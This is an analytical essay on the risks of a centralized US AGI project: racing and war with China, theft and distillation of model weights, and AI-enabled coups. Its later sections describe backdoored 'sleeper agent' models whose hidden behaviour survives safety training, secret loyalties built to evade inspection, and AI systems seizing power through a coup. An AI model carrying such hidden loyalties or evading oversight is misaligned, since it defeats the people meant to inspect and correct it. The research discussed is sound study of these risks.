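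Hadshar and Davidson expect bureaucracy and reduced innovation to slow a single project. A large government project may need more approvals for each decision, and if its managers choose the wrong technical approach, no other lab would be there to try a better one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress.

Whether a merger would speed up or delay AGI depends partly on how close AGI is. Pooling chips gives a one-time head start, while delays from bureaucracy accumulate. If the merged project advanced only three-quarters as fast as the separate labs would have, it would lose three months of its 9.5-month head start each year and fall behind where they would have been after a little over three years. With these invented numbers, the merger would bring AGI forward if AGI were two years away but delay it if AGI were five years away.

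Bureaucracy is a poor substitute for a planned pause, even for people who want slower AI development. It slows safety work along with everything else, and most of the delay may come before there are dangerous models to study. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the problems of stronger ones. Hadshar and Davidson think that safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. A single project could stop at that point without losing to a domestic competitor, even if pooled chips had brought it there sooner.

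## Would a national project provoke a race or a war with China?

Merging the American labs would not remove their Chinese rivals, so the safety case for a national project depends on its lead over China. Aschenbrenner would use part of that lead to work on safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for a year and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. Forethought notes that, paradoxically, the United States could gain time to go slowly at the most dangerous stage by speeding up early.

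An American national project could change when both countries reach AGI, so it could lengthen or shorten the American lead. Suppose American companies would reach AGI 12 months before China, and merging them brings the American date forward by six months. If China does not react, the lead grows to 18 months. If China merges its own companies and brings its date forward by nine months, the lead shrinks to nine months, and both countries reach AGI sooner, after less safety research.

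Forethought thinks China might centralize faster and more efficiently than the United States. China might also try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even if China did nothing, a president who paused a project that Congress had paid for in order to beat China would seem to be giving up the race at the critical moment, however large the lead was.

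### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this reply most fully. It argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It works out what follows from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make, without trying to prove that superintelligence is near or would be powerful. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

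A decisive advantage requires AI capabilities to jump very quickly, because with gradual progress other countries would keep up or step in in time. It also requires the new system to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from this.

The first danger is that the project could provoke a war. If China believes that an American superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it will see the project as a threat to its survival well before the system is finished. Chinese leaders might then think that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional missiles, is less dangerous than waiting. They would have to attack early, because on this assumption they could not stop the finished system.

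Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But the data centers, the electricity they use and the movements of top researchers would be very hard to hide.
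- China might expect to win. But that requires a close race, in which the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

The last of these weakens the argument for a national project the most, because the large and obvious lead that gives the project the most time to be careful also gives China the strongest motive to attack.

The second danger is that the developers lose control of the system. If it improves fast enough to overtake every rival, they have little time to test their methods of controlling it. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. The third danger is that the few people who command such a system could use it to overpower their own country.

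The race-focused definition counts only loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, and the concentration-focused definition adds lasting rule by a few. A war with China could kill many millions of people and still not count under either definition, unless it led to extinction or to lasting rule by a few. Judging a national project only by these definitions therefore leaves out one of the largest harms it could cause.

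Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. Others may want a national project because AGI would make the country richer and its army somewhat stronger, and China would have less reason to attack such a project. But a modest advantage is a weak reason to accept the risks of a crash program.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Many supporters of a race accept that it would be dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by building superintelligence whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and builds superintelligence only because it fears that the other will.

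They illustrate this with a payoff table that contains a mistake. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, the table gives the United States the payoffs in the middle column below. The last column shows the payoffs that a trust dilemma requires.

| What the countries do | US payoff as printed | US payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the US holds back | 2 | 0 |
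| Only the US builds | 0 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |

In the table as printed, if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 0 by building. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by holding back and 1 by building. Holding back is better whatever China does, so trust would not matter. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one country builds, the other should build too, so they clearly mean something else. Swapping the 0 and the 2 makes the table match their text.

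The corrected numbers also show how much trust the United States would need. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States can expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it builds. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/9.

An 11% chance that China will hold back would be enough. This fits Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, but the 11% figure depends heavily on numbers they chose only as an illustration. If the only country to build gets 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50%. If it gets 2 but the only country to hold back gets −10, because foreign domination is much worse than a dangerous race, the threshold is about 58%. If the only country to build gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough.

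An example elsewhere in *The Manhattan Trap* implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk, even though doing so risks everyone's lives.

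By the same reasoning, this government would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. More generally, a country close to success will hold back only if it trusts its rival more than its own project. If its leaders thought the risk of war or loss of control left the project with only a 50% chance of ending well, they would need to be just over 50% sure that China would hold back. Engineers' confidence in their safety methods could therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

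Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect frightened officials to accept such gambles. They contrast a possible double-digit risk of losing control with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They try to resolve the dilemma by lowering the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophes it could cause, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

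That is true only in a narrow sense. With the new numbers, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back, as long as the other holds back. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, so the slightest doubt about the other country is a reason to race. For holding back to be the better choice, it has to bring some extra benefit, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would have substantial benefits of its own. They also point out that these tables treat the other country's choice as fixed. But one country's crash program may convince the other that it has to start one.

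### Could each side check on the other?

Arms control agreements are rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem. Satellites can see the huge data centers that training requires, and a country could keep its military AI in separate buildings that inspectors never enter.

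They also assume that a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI development. This is doubtful because the American companies pursuing superintelligence earn money from the models they train along the way. An inspector who found a large training run would have to work out whether it was for the next commercial model or for something much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

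A national project could provoke China more than any other kind of AGI project, but it could also be the easiest kind to give up in a negotiation. A government that controlled its country's only frontier project could stop it with one order, and foreign inspectors would have fewer developers to watch.

### Would China really attack?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States might race and lose, in addition to the risks of war and loss of control. They argue that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States can reach superintelligence before China attacks, and can then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. The plan also requires American leaders who want to use their lead to improve safety. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues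 saw little sign that the Trump administration cared whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would start a war to stop an American project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers over research that looks harmless would be an extraordinary step. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

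War could also start without a deliberate attempt to stop the project. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country that was falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. A fight over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and escalate because of the island's chip factories. These risks come from military competition in AI generally, and a national project would add to them only to the extent that it intensified that competition.

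### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to stop each other's projects, mostly without war. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a country would not try to dominate the world with AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

Rivals could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt training data or model weights so that the finished model was disappointing and nobody knew why. If that failed, they could openly hack cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centers, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

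They consider a Manhattan Project for superintelligence an ideal target. They imagine a desert compound that satellites could easily see, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage the construction. Katzke and Futerman argue that gathering a country's AI development in one place to protect its secrets also makes it easier to destroy in one attack, whereas several companies with scattered data centers are harder to stop.

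Hendrycks and colleagues say that this kind of deterrence is already the default, but it depends on conditions that may not last. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, yet weak enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage the project. They rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and a US national project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that attacks on data centers cannot stop progress in algorithms and chips, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it forever.

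A threat also deters a government only if its leaders believe it. If leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, they will neither make the threat convincingly nor fear it. They might change their minds only during an intelligence explosion, when they would have very little time to agree on which attacks were acceptable.

### What happened in the war games

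Nobody has seen two countries race to superintelligence, but people have often simulated such a race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams, usually two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies.

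In each turn, which represented about two years, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort among AI technologies. Teams could keep some moves secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice, and usually made a final roll to determine whether the most advanced AI was safe.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan to take over its chip factories. No team ever delayed its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that option in almost every game.

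That last result counts against the idea that a country with a lead will use it to improve safety. Other results are more favorable to a national project. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalization solved coordination problems best, especially together with international agreements. They also saw China respond violently in some games where both governments had left AI mostly to companies, and this was more common when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety. China may therefore find a race between American companies as alarming as a government project.

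These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what each move achieved, and later wrote the study from their own recollections. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were Westerners interested in AI risk, and no game took place in China. Players knew when the game was about to end, so they could attack in the last turn without facing the consequences. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as showing regular "direct military conflict", but the study's example of an attack by the runner-up is a hacking operation. The games are better evidence that informed people find these situations hard to escape than they are of how often real countries would go to war.

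### Is China racing to AGI?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. He found that the people who make this argument often admit they know little about China.

Most of the public evidence suggests that China's government has had other priorities. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were concentrating on making models efficient, getting businesses to use AI, and putting it into machines. He attributed this partly to official policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people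 associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

Some analysts disagree that China cares only about applications of AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that China and the United States are in a race to AGI, and that China's national government shares that goal with companies such as DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) says the Chinese state builds computing centers and pays for research, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

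Both sides of the debate over whether China is racing can explain away much of the other's evidence. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imaginary skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". An imaginary believer replies that Ding was only trying not to alarm the Americans. The same reply could be made to any peaceful statement, so it is not evidence that China is racing. The state's computing centers are not strong evidence either, since a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories would also need them.

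In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. He thinks Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which may affect how they think about risk.

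That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development. A few days later, President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Overall, the evidence shows that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that the state supports them, but not that the state has begun its own crash program.

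### If China will race anyway

The best argument that China will race regardless holds even if no such program exists yet. American companies openly pursue superintelligence, American officials talk about dominance, and the United States limits China's access to advanced chips, though it has repeatedly loosened some of those limits. If Chinese leaders come to believe superintelligence would be decisive, they will have enough reason to race whether the American companies are separate or merged. They also have a system for directing state money and private companies towards a national goal, and they could start racing before outsiders noticed.

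If this is right, a national project would provoke less extra racing than its critics fear, because a country that is already going as fast as it can has little room to speed up. Chips are probably the tightest limit on China's pace. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls them China's greatest vulnerability, and the Chinese government could not quickly supply more of them even if it decided to.

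But even if China cannot speed up, it can respond in other ways. If it had too few chips to catch up, its leaders would face a large American lead with little hope of winning, and they would then be most tempted to steal the model, sabotage the project or seize Taiwan. If they are not yet racing, a publicly announced American crash program could persuade them to start. Supporters of a national project therefore need a plan for reassuring China as well as for outrunning it. The Commission did not offer one in 2024, and Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits would require China to trust a United States powerful enough to break its word.

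## Would a single project be harder to steal from?

An American lead over China would disappear if Chinese spies copied the model that produced it. Criminals or terrorists could also steal the model, which would spread dangerous abilities to people whom no treaty binds. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief pays only the running cost, and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

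Theft is most dangerous to a cautious project when it goes unnoticed. RAND found that most intrusions by the most skilled hackers go undiscovered for years. A project that believed it was a year ahead might pause for six months to work on safety while its rival was already running the same model.

### RAND's five levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, getting a spy hired and seizing the building with soldiers. Probably only capable states could use eight of them. A company that blocks one route is still exposed to the others. Drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts, RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

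| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
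| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. No existing products could protect a system connected to the internet from a determined, capable state, and some of the necessary changes might take years. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

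### Where the leading companies stood in 2026

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic's own view is similar to these outside judgments. It acknowledged in August that it could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

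Much weaker attackers have already gained unauthorized access at OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies the OpenAI hackers as researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. At Anthropic, a few contractors from data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The flaw remained exploitable for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April. The contractors did not take any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

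The companies are trying to catch up on security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs.

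### One target or several?

Other things being equal, Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection.

Having fewer systems matters because a spy needs to steal from only one lab near the frontier, and can choose the worst-guarded. Suppose three labs each have an independent 20% chance of losing their weights to China. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project with a 40% chance of theft would then be safer than the three labs together, even though it would be twice as likely to be robbed as any one of them. But if the same methods would work against all three labs, their combined risk could be close to 20%, and a single project would have to be about as secure as each lab to match it.

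A thief might also get a better model from a single project. The weakest of three labs might have a model some months behind the best, whereas a single project would have the best model in the country, perhaps trained on all the labs' chips.

For that reason, Forethought thinks a single project might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defenses were ready. A merger would make the early period especially risky, because thousands of people would be changing offices, managers and access rights while foreign intelligence services watched closely. Every additional employee or building also gives attackers another way in, so a project much larger than the labs it replaced could be more exposed than all of them together.

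Government protection does not guarantee that a project is safe from theft. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Katzke and Futerman point out that if the project did keep spies out, rivals who could no longer keep pace by stealing from it would have more reason to attack it, especially if it were all on one site.

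Forethought leaves open whether centralizing would make theft less likely overall. It thinks centralizing would do more to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to get through strong defenses and would have an even stronger motive to try. This is awkward for supporters of a national project, who worry most about theft by China.

### State-grade security for several companies

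A government could get much of the benefit without a merger by providing or requiring strong security at every frontier lab. Forethought thinks companies might meet even very high standards, because so much money would depend on it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

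Isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow a company's research. If a rule required these measures of every American lab, none would lose ground to another by adopting them, though all might lose ground to Chinese labs.

Level 5 is harder to reach while selling access to a model. RAND's design keeps weights on an isolated network except when they are serving users, and RAND thought that serving users securely at this level would require new hardware. A single project that sold no access could keep all its weights isolated. But this advantage comes from not selling access, so several labs could isolate their strongest unreleased models in the same way. A single project would also lose much of the advantage if it let many companies sell access to its models, which Forethought suggests as a way to spread power.

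### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had wartime powers, armed guards and censors who read the mail. Even so, the Soviet Union received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the first test.

The description came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team. He explained how the bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, whom the laboratory had hired at 18, separately passed on information about implosion, so Soviet officials could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of molds for the explosives. George Koval reported on the production of nuclear materials at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio.

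General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had tried to prevent such leaks by dividing it into compartments, so that each person knew only what the job required. This worked fairly well in the factories, where most workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. But the physicists at Los Alamos could not design the bomb without talking to each other, so their director, Robert Oppenheimer, got Groves to accept regular seminars that cut across the compartments.

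Compartments also didn't stop spies whose jobs gave them access to the secrets. Fuchs worked on implosion, and Koval checked for radiation in many buildings. Groves had relied on Britain to vet Fuchs, although British security had an old report that he was a Communist. An international AGI project could have the same weakness, because each member would depend on the others' vetting.

A committee of Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet atomic program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates one to two years. That fits the dates of the Soviet tests, which were of a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949 and a lighter, more powerful Soviet design in September 1951. The American lead lasted just over four years. By Holloway's estimate, it would have lasted five or six without the spies, so espionage shortened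 it by between a fifth and a third.

They could not shorten it more because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A country that stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model, and might be using it within days.

The information Fuchs passed on was more like an AI lab's methods than its weights. A later RAND report finds that algorithmic insights, such as better ways to train a model, are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through conversation. Nobody can memorize the weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes, and moving that much data is easier to detect and block. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a single AGI project would leak its methods, but weaker evidence that it would lose its weights. We also can't know whether several American bomb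 projects would have leaked more or less than one.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but American AI companies' terms of use forbid rivals from doing it to theirs.

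On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They described companies buying access through gray-market resellers, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching routes automatically when blocked.

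Beijing replied the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). She also said she had not read the reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, but also called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry's response sounds more like a defense of distillation than a denial.

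The agencies give long lists of models and methods, but they are less convincing about how much distillation matters. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. That doesn't follow, since a company could distill on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own research. The agencies also got some dates wrong, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, when those models came out in August and September 2025. These errors don't refute the accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

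Guarding weights more closely does not stop distillation. A single project could stop most of it by keeping its models to itself, but then nobody else could use them. If it sold access, it could at least monitor all the requests in one place, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly spread theirs across several American providers to avoid detection. Separate companies could monitor requests almost as well by sharing what they see, as the agencies recommend. In either case, outsiders can distill only the models they can use, so distillation would not directly erase a lead in unreleased ones.

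### Whom else secrecy keeps out

Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet agents had been reporting on Allied bomb research for more than three years.

An AGI project with level 5 security could have a similar problem. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights should be in the "low tens". Such a small group would be easier to protect from spies, but hardly anyone else could check what the system could do or whose orders it followed. Every outside evaluator or congressional aide the project admitted would be one more person a foreign service could bribe or blackmail, so the project's managers would always have a defensible reason to refuse. They could use the same reason to hide accidents, or to turn away foreign inspectors who might have reassured China.

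Some security measures can protect against both theft and misuse. RAND's level 3, for example, calls for monitoring sensitive uses of the weights and requiring more than one person to approve them. These rules could stop an official from misusing the model, but only if some of the people who approve requests and read the logs do not answer to that official.

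## How could a single project lead to a coup or permanent rule by a few?

Tight security would leave a small group in charge of the country's strongest AI, with few outsiders able to check on it. Until now, small groups have needed many other people to hold power. They rely on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do all these jobs would let a small group hold power without these people's cooperation.

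### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as head of the German government. The army's leaders would not fire on the rebels, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut the city down. Kapp gave up in less than a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent forces to the Russian parliament, where his rival Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Commanders of an elite KGB unit would not storm the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

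Refusing an order often doesn't stop it from being carried out. When General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, China's leaders imprisoned him and found other officers. Still, plotters cannot count on obedience, and each person whose cooperation they need might expose them. If a coup needs 50 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving it away, the chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

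If 50 copies of one AI model replace the officers, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, because they have the same training. If the model has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, the plot has about a 90% chance of staying secret. A plotter who controls the training can also test the model's reaction in advance and retrain it until it obeys, which isn't possible with human officers.

*Liberty by Design* describes human refusal as an implicit guardrail. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to, and employees who go along with a crime may still tell the public. Constitutions rarely mention these checks because their drafters could take them for granted. A country that automates its offices and army could therefore lose these checks without changing any law.

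Developers already train AI systems to refuse some harmful requests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But the people who train the system choose its principles, and they may be the ones whose orders it should refuse.

### AI workforces that answer to one leader

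*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. In the simplest, a head of government or a military commander replaces human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader.

Automating a government could make a coup possible even if no one planned one at the start. A government might automate its tax office to save money and its air defenses because people react too slowly. Each system would need instructions about whom to obey, and the obvious choice is the official at the top. If a president who had automated enough of the government lost an election and refused to leave, the police and the army might have too few people left to remove him.

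A single project would make it easier for a few people to seize power or rule permanently, because it would bring AI developers closer to the head of government. Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the US government however many there are, but points out that the president's attention is limited, so with fewer projects, each would be more closely tied to the White House. The project would gain government resources, the president would gain influence over the AI, and neither would have much independence from the other. The essay *Locked Down* warns that controlling AI on security grounds could leave frontier AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

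The project would also be the army's only domestic source of the most advanced AI. A leader who wanted all the army's AI systems to obey him personally would therefore need only the project director's cooperation, and he could probably replace a director who refused. If several companies supplied the army, he would need help from each of them, and any of them might object.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system behaves normally when people test it and acts for that person or group later, perhaps when it recognizes a signal or judges that it could succeed. Someone with no public office could use this route. For example, the head of an AI project could sell the army systems that pass every inspection but later turn against the government.

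Developers can already train a model to hide a behavior until a trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. When the researchers trained some models against examples of their bad behavior, the models sometimes became better at recognizing the trigger, which made the behavior harder to find. Anthropic later found that a simple measurement of these models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. But an inspector needs the model's internal data to make this measurement, and someone deliberately hiding a loyalty in a model might find a way around it.

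A secret loyalty useful for a coup would also have to be much more sophisticated than a response to a date. The system would have to infer what its master wanted in unforeseen situations, and wait months or years without being detected. Nobody has shown that this is possible. Davidson and colleagues expect it to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, because each generation could build the loyalty into the next without any human engineer having to know.

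A fictional scenario illustrates the danger of a centralized project. In 2030 the US government merges the country's AI development and computing power into "Project Prometheus". Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them hide a loyalty to him in every later model. Outside experts find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army installs the models in its drones, tanks and communications. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, combat robots surround the White House and the director takes over.

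The story shows why rivals matter, though it isn't evidence that this would happen. Forethought argues in a research note that a single project could probably install secret loyalties in its AI more easily, since few people outside it would have the expertise to expose them. Competitors also have a motive to look for them, because proof that a rival's AI secretly serves its chief executive would drive away the rival's customers.

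However, a competitor can usually only send a model questions and study its answers, which is a poor way to find a disposition that appears only when a coup is possible. Having several companies would give a government a larger pool of qualified inspectors, but someone would still have to give them access to the weights and training records.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people could also seize power if they alone had access to AI much stronger than everyone else's. Such a system could find weaknesses in military networks, design weapons, plan a campaign against political opponents and write propaganda tailored to each voter. If everyone had a similar system, others could use theirs to repair the networks and expose the campaign.

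The chips used to train a frontier model can later run a very large number of copies of it. A director who got around the project's rules could use those copies as expert planners and hackers for a private goal, such as seizing power, and might not need to train a special model to do so.

A single project removes the commercial pressure to sell the best models. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a competitor that sells one nearly as good. A government-funded national project with no domestic competitor could reserve its best model for a few officials indefinitely without losing customers. Forethought adds that courts, newspapers, opposition parties and ordinary people would then have far weaker AI than the government they were supposed to keep in check. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but its leaders could reverse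 that policy, whereas a company that has to compete cannot easily stop selling.

A coup could also help AI systems take power for themselves. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who used AI to overthrow a government would have to trust it with the job, and could not easily call on other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have given it the weapons and removed everyone who might stop it. So someone who uses the race-focused definition also has a reason to worry about human coups.

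### What AI companies did in late 2026

Anthropic already uses its models in research to improve later ones. In November 2026, it said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using the model in this research.

If AI takes over most AI research, fewer employees will need to understand how a model was trained, and fewer will be able to notice a secret loyalty in it. But a company that uses AI in research may still need its researchers, and research is very different from policing or fighting. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing the frontier had influence partly because their companies could not easily replace them.

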